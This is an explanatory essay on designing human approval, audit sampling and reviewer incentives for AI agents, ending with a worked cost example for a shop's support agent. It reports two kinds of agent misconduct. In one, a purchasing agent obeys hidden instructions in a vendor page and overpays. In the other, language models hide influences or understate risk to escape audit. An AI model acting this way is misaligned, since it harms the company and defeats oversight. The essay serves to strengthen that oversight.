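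The recoverable share also shrinks with time. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a purchasing agent that may reorder supplies for up to 50,000 rupees at a time. One vendor's catalogue page contains hidden instructions to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent obeys and overpays by 20% on forty orders before the monthly review. A weekly review would have stopped it after roughly ten. A company that replaces approval with audit must therefore also decide how soon to audit.

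A company can sometimes make an action easier to undo instead of reviewing it more. It could hold outgoing emails for an hour, for instance, or keep deleted files for a week. This raises v for every action in the class, including those that nobody audits.

### When to audit a sample

If each audit corrects only the action it examines, and the actions are alike, a company should audit either all of them or none, because the total value is proportional to the number of audits. If each audit is worth $2.07, auditing 500 of 10,000 actions is worth $1,035, while auditing all of them is worth $20,700. If each audit loses 60 cents, auditing 500 loses $300, so it is better to audit none. The calculation so far therefore gives no reason to audit a fixed percentage of actions, as companies often do.

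The result changes if errors feed on one another. Darapaneni and colleagues write the expected cost per action as

r·(1 − a) + h·a·(1 + βa),

where a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, h is the expected harm from an unreviewed action, and β measures how much errors spread through other unreviewed actions. When β is zero, the answer is again all or none. When β is 1.5 and the harm is 30% of the cost of a review, the cheapest choice is to leave 78% of actions unreviewed. At 80% of the cost, it is to leave only 8% unreviewed. The formula assumes that reviewers catch everything, and Darapaneni and colleagues say that nobody has estimated its parameters in a real deployment. It supports partial review of actions that build on each other, but it can't supply the percentage.

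#### Learning from a sample

Auditing a sample of actions makes more sense when one audit can prevent later harm. Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions a week, and a fault in its instructions makes 20 of them harmful, at $50 each. The expected loss is 50 cents per action. If an audit costs 60 cents, auditing these actions only to correct them individually costs more than it saves.

But someone who finds one faulty action may be able to fix the instructions. A 5% random sample has a 64% chance of including at least one of the 20, because the chance of missing them all is 0.95^20, or 36%. Over two weeks, the chance of finding one rises to 87%. The sample costs about $60 a week, and the fault costs $1,000 a week for as long as it lasts. Auditing everything would find the fault about half a week sooner on average, which would save about $560 once, but it would cost an extra $1,140 every week,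 including weeks with no fault.

The chance is 64% only if the auditor recognises every faulty action she sees. If she recognises 80% of them, it falls to 56%. Sampling is also poor protection against a single disastrous action, since a 5% sample has a 95% chance of missing it. The company learns nothing useful unless the auditor can reach someone able to change the agent, a link that was missing at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in.

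#### Spending limited attention

Reviewers' time is limited too, and a long queue raises the cost of every review. If a reviewer gets careless after many harmless requests, each unnecessary request also makes her worse at reviewing the necessary ones. If her catch rate fell from 17% to 5%, as in Anthropic's test, her review in the $5,000 example would be worth 25 cents instead of 85 cents. She should therefore see the actions most likely to be wrong.

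*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for choosing which AI decisions to audit. The AI system or a separate verifier gives each decision a confidence score. Before the decisions become final, an expert reviews all those that score below a threshold and a small random share of the rest, so the selected decisions need prior approval. The software adjusts the threshold as she finds errors. If she spot-checks 5% of the high-scoring decisions, each error she finds among them represents about 20 errors, so the threshold rises sharply and she reviews more decisions.

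Gibbs and colleagues prove that the share of errors escaping review approaches a target the company chooses, however poor the confidence scores are. The scores affect only how many decisions the company has to review. If it picked decisions to review at random, it would have to review 90% of them to let no more than 10% of errors through, and useful scores would let it review fewer.

The guarantee is much weaker when errors are rare. The possible gap between the actual share and the target is at least 1 divided by the product of the spot-check rate and the number of errors. With a 5% rate and 20 errors, the gap could be 100 percentage points, so nothing is guaranteed. Reducing it to 10 points requires more than 200 errors, which means over 200,000 actions if one in 1,000 is harmful. Errors were much more common in the paper's two safety tests, where 30% and 21% of the AI responses were unsafe.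 Gibbs and colleagues also offer a version that limits unreviewed errors as a share of all decisions, which works better when errors are rare.

They also assume that the expert is always right and that every review costs the same. The guarantee fails if a reviewer misses most of the dangerous commands, because the software counts her approvals as correct and relaxes its checks.

### Whether the prospect of audit changes behaviour

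An audit can also deter harm, if the agent behaves better because it expects to be checked. The company can learn about faults by secretly checking a sample, but an audit can deter people only if they know about it beforehand. An announced audit can deter them even if the auditor finds nothing.

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) tested whether audits deter corruption in more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Villages normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Before construction, randomly chosen villages learned that they would certainly be audited. Engineers later made independent estimates of what each road should have cost, and Olken compared these with the official spending. Telling villages that an audit was certain reduced the unexplained share of spending by eight percentage points. Inviting more villagers to help monitor the projects had little effect on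 average.

AI agents lack the officials' fear of punishment or disgrace, but there is some evidence that language models can respond to an audit rule. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked five commercial models to report how much each part of a question had influenced their answer. A verifier could test a report by changing one part of the question and seeing whether the answer changed, but it could test only some parts. If the verifier tested the parts that a model called important, the model could avoid testing by claiming that nothing was important. When the researchers spelled out the payoffs, the rule almost always determined whether the models hid influences or reported them truthfully.

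This shows that models can work out what an audit rule rewards when someone explains it to them, but not that a coding agent deletes fewer files because it expects an audit next week. The experiment concerned explanations, and real agents seldom receive a statement of payoffs. Researchers could test deterrence directly by telling an agent, in a random half of its sessions, that someone will audit every action, then comparing the harm in both halves. Until someone runs that test, a company should set its audit rate as if audits did not deter the agent.

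Deterrence could still work on people, including those whose claims an AI system decides. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) studies audit policies for applicants who may misreport their assets to obtain a benefit. The principal can fix the audit probabilities in advance or choose them after seeing the reports, and the applicants anticipate her policy.

If an agent's own statement of risk or confidence decides which actions a person checks, the agent can avoid a check by understating the risk. Zhang and colleagues show that running a small share of tests at random, regardless of what the model reports, makes truthful reporting better for the model than hiding everything. Gibbs and colleagues' method also includes spot-checks that don't depend on the score.

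#### Spending limits and requests for more

*The Capital Budgeting Process* (Harris and Raviv, 1996) uses the threat of audit to explain why firms give managers spending limits. A division manager knows how productive an investment would be, but headquarters doesn't. Headquarters can't rely on the manager's word, because he prefers a larger budget whatever the investment is worth. It can learn the truth through an audit, but audits cost money.

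In their model, headquarters does best to set an initial limit up to which the manager can spend without questions. If he asks for more, it audits the request with some probability. It gives him what the investment justifies if it audits, and a compromise amount if it doesn't. A manager with a poor investment is better off taking the initial limit, because an audit might leave him with less. The firm saves most of the cost of auditing, but it spends too much on poor investments and too little on very good ones.

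A company could set a similar limit for a purchasing agent, letting it spend up to $200 freely and possibly reviewing requests above that. The limit would work because software can enforce it regardless of the agent's goals. Random audits of larger requests are harder to justify, since they work by discouraging the manager from asking. If the prospect of an audit doesn't discourage the agent, the company should apply the cost rule to requests above the limit, and will usually review all or none of them. The agent may also not be inclined to seek a larger budget, in which case its requests are more honest than the manager's would be.

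### Reviewers who bear little of the loss

The calculations above treat the catch rate as fixed, but it depends on how closely the reviewer chooses to look. Suppose the company loses $5,000 when she misses a harmful action, while she expects only a reprimand, which she would pay $200 to avoid. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a careful review with an 89% catch rate saves the company an expected $4.45. It saves her only 18 cents and takes effort she values at $1. She therefore has good reason to click "approve" without a careful review, and a stricter rule requiring her signature won't change that.

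Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, study this conflict more generally. In their model, a worker can do a task herself, give it to an AI system and check the result, or give it to the system without checking. She weighs her own rewards and losses against her effort, while her employer usually has more at stake. The researchers prove that small differences in her ability can abruptly change which option she chooses. They also prove that a worker who is bad at checking can become less valuable to her employer once she has access to AI, even though she acts rationally. A more capable AI system can make this worse by leading more such workers to stop doing the task themselves.

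The switches are abrupt partly because the model assumes that the worker's gain rises in proportion to the share of work she delegates. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that grows faster as she delegates more, some workers delegate part of their work and the change is smoother, but the conflict of interest remains.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with data on radiologists. One clinician working alone got 44.7% of cases completely right, and the AI system got 36.8%. With the system's output, the clinician got 39.5% and took about a third less time. In the model, these accuracy figures imply that the clinician detected only about 9% of the system's errors. But the percentages correspond to 17, 14 and 15 of 38 cases, so the estimate rests on a difference of one case. Huang and colleagues present the example as a way to fill in the model's parameters and don't claim that it validates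 the model.

One suggestion is that an employer could pay reviewers directly for checking if it can observe how much they check. Time spent on the approval screen would be a poor measure, because a reviewer can leave the screen open without reading it. A better measure is the share of planted errors the reviewer finds, which also gives the employer the catch rate it needs for the cost rule.

### Masking: when good review hides a weak agent

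When a company measures only finished work, effective review can make review look less necessary. Azevedo (2026) calls this masking in *Minimal Oversight*. In the paper's main example, the agent's recorded success rate before correction is 66.7%, and reviewers correct 70% of its errors, so the finished work is right in 90% of cases (66.7% + 0.70 × 33.3%). A manager who mistook 90% for the agent's own success rate might remove the reviewers, which would raise the share of wrong results from 10% to 33%.

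The 66.7% figure is cautious. The agent in the example succeeds 80% of the time, but Azevedo discounts old evidence and does not count missing evidence as success. At the true rate, finished work would be right 94% of the time, and removing the reviewers would raise errors from 6% to 20%. Masking is a serious problem at either rate. To avoid it, Azevedo recommends recording each result before and after correction.

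The same arithmetic shows how much review a quality target requires. If the agent succeeds with probability s before review, and the company wants a success rate q, reviewers must check at least this share of its work:

(q − s) / ((1 − s)·c).

If an agent succeeds 55% of the time and reviewers catch 65% of its failures, the company would need to audit 85% of all work to reach its target of 80% success. If reviewers catch 13.6% of failures, even auditing everything would raise success only to 61%, so the company would need a better agent or better reviewers.

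Azevedo also estimates how long an agent can run before people must step in, by dividing its margin above the quality target by the rate at which its quality declines. In a reconstructed software workflow, a margin of 6.4 percentage points and a decline of 1.2 points per period give about five periods. This is a good argument for permissions that expire, although few companies know how fast their agents' quality declines.

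Another of the paper's formulas divides delegated work among tasks and gives the most to those on which the agent succeeds about 75% of the time. Taken literally, it would give no work to an agent that never failed. It is probably a better guide to where review is useful than to how much a company should delegate.

| Result | Status |
|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues: thresholds between manual work, checked delegation and unchecked delegation | Proved for a rational worker, under the model's assumptions |
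| Huang and colleagues: radiology figures | An illustration from one clinician; not a test of the model |
| Azevedo: masking and the minimum share of review | Follows by algebra if the catch rate is fixed |
| Azevedo: upper limit on what reviewed delegation can achieve | Proved only for reviews chosen at random at a fixed rate |
| Azevedo: time until people must step in | An approximation; simulations showed the same trend, but the formula gave times about 20% too long |
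| Either paper's advice in a working company | Untested |

Azevedo's simulations use the paper's own assumptions, so they mainly check its algebra. Real reviewers' catch rates change with workload and fatigue, and agents' errors are often correlated. A company can follow the advice to separate raw from corrected results without accepting the rest of the theory.

### Setting the burden for one agent

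Consider an online shop whose support agent answers questions about orders, issues refunds and deletes customer accounts. The shop could set its duties in six steps:

1. Group actions with a similar chance of harm, possible loss and chance of repair. A $20 refund and a $900 refund belong in different classes.
2. Estimate the chance of harm from past cases, and measure the reviewers' catch rate with planted errors.
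3. For each class, compare the value of prior approval with that of auditing every action.
4. If neither pays, audit a small random sample to find new faults.
5. Decide what to log, who can read it and when to delete it.
6. Write down in advance which results would tighten or loosen the duties.

An organization that hasn't yet deployed an agent can start planning its audit requirements from records of how its staff handled earlier cases. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) uses such records to estimate how many cases would finish safely with a given amount of human involvement. Its estimates of the automated steps' accuracy differed from the results on later cases in the same records by an average of 3.4 percentage points. That is close enough for a first plan, but past cases may not include the mistakes an agent would make.

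Suppose the shop's reviewers catch 60% of harmful actions and wrongly block 2% of harmless ones, and each wrong block costs $15. An approval costs $2 and an audit costs $1.50.

| Action | Number a month | Chance of harm | Loss | Share recoverable | Net value per approval | Net value per audit | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question | 20,000 | 0.2% | $10 | 50% | –$2.29 | –$1.49 | Log; sample 100 |
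| Refund up to $50 | 5,000 | 1% | $30 | 50% | –$2.12 | –$1.41 | Log; sample 100 |
| Larger refund | 300 | 2% | $400 | 50% | $2.51 | $0.90 | Prior approval |
| Delete an account | 50 | 1% | $2,000 | 10% | $9.70 | –$0.30 | Prior approval |

The shop would pay for 350 approvals and 200 audits a month, about $1,000 in total. Approving all 25,350 actions would cost $50,700 and prevent only about $1,140 more in losses. The agent can therefore take nearly 99% of its actions without approval, while people still approve those that could cost the most.

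The shop could also change the software to hide a deleted account for a week before erasing it. An audit during that week might recover 95% of the loss. Each audit would then be worth $9.90, slightly more than an approval, and the customer wouldn't have to wait. The shop would need to keep enough of the auditor's time free for her to check every deletion within the week.

#### Storage and privacy

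If each record takes 200 kilobytes, a year of logs fills about 61 gigabytes, which costs less than $2 a month to store at three cents per gigabyte. The larger cost comes from the risk of leaking customers' names, addresses and complaints. If the logs cover 100,000 customers, a leak would cost $10 per customer, and the chance of a leak is 1% a year, the expected cost is $10,000 a year, nearly as much as the shop spends on review.

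The shop could reduce the expected cost of a leak by deleting the text of conversations after three months and keeping only the action, the amount, the permission and the reviewer's decision. If customers' messages are spread evenly over the year and the shortened records are harmless in a leak, the expected cost falls to about $2,500. Old complaints would be harder to investigate, so the shop should keep the text long enough for most complaints to arrive and to meet any legal minimum. Sampling also reduces privacy, because a stranger reads the customer's conversation. The auditor can usually judge a refund without seeing the customer's name or address.

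#### Revising the duties

The shop should record every refund as the agent first proposed it, so that the reviewers' corrections don't make the agent look better than it is. Prior approval of larger refunds is no longer worth its cost when fewer than about 0.96% of them are harmful. Since reviewers catch only 60% of errors, they would need to check roughly 520 consecutive refunds without finding an error before the shop could be confident that the rate was that low, which would take almost two months. The shop could then replace prior approval with reviews of a random sample, but the reviewers should first pass another test with planted errors, because a clean record could also mean that they had stopped looking.

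The samples can give an early warning. In a monthly sample of 100 small refunds, the auditor should find an average of 0.6 harmful ones if nothing has changed. She would find three or more by chance in only about 2% of months, so the shop could reasonably respond to three by requiring approval until someone finds the cause. The shop should also tighten the duties after a new model, new instructions or a new tool, even if the samples look clean, because, as in Utah, a clean record applies only to the version that produced it.
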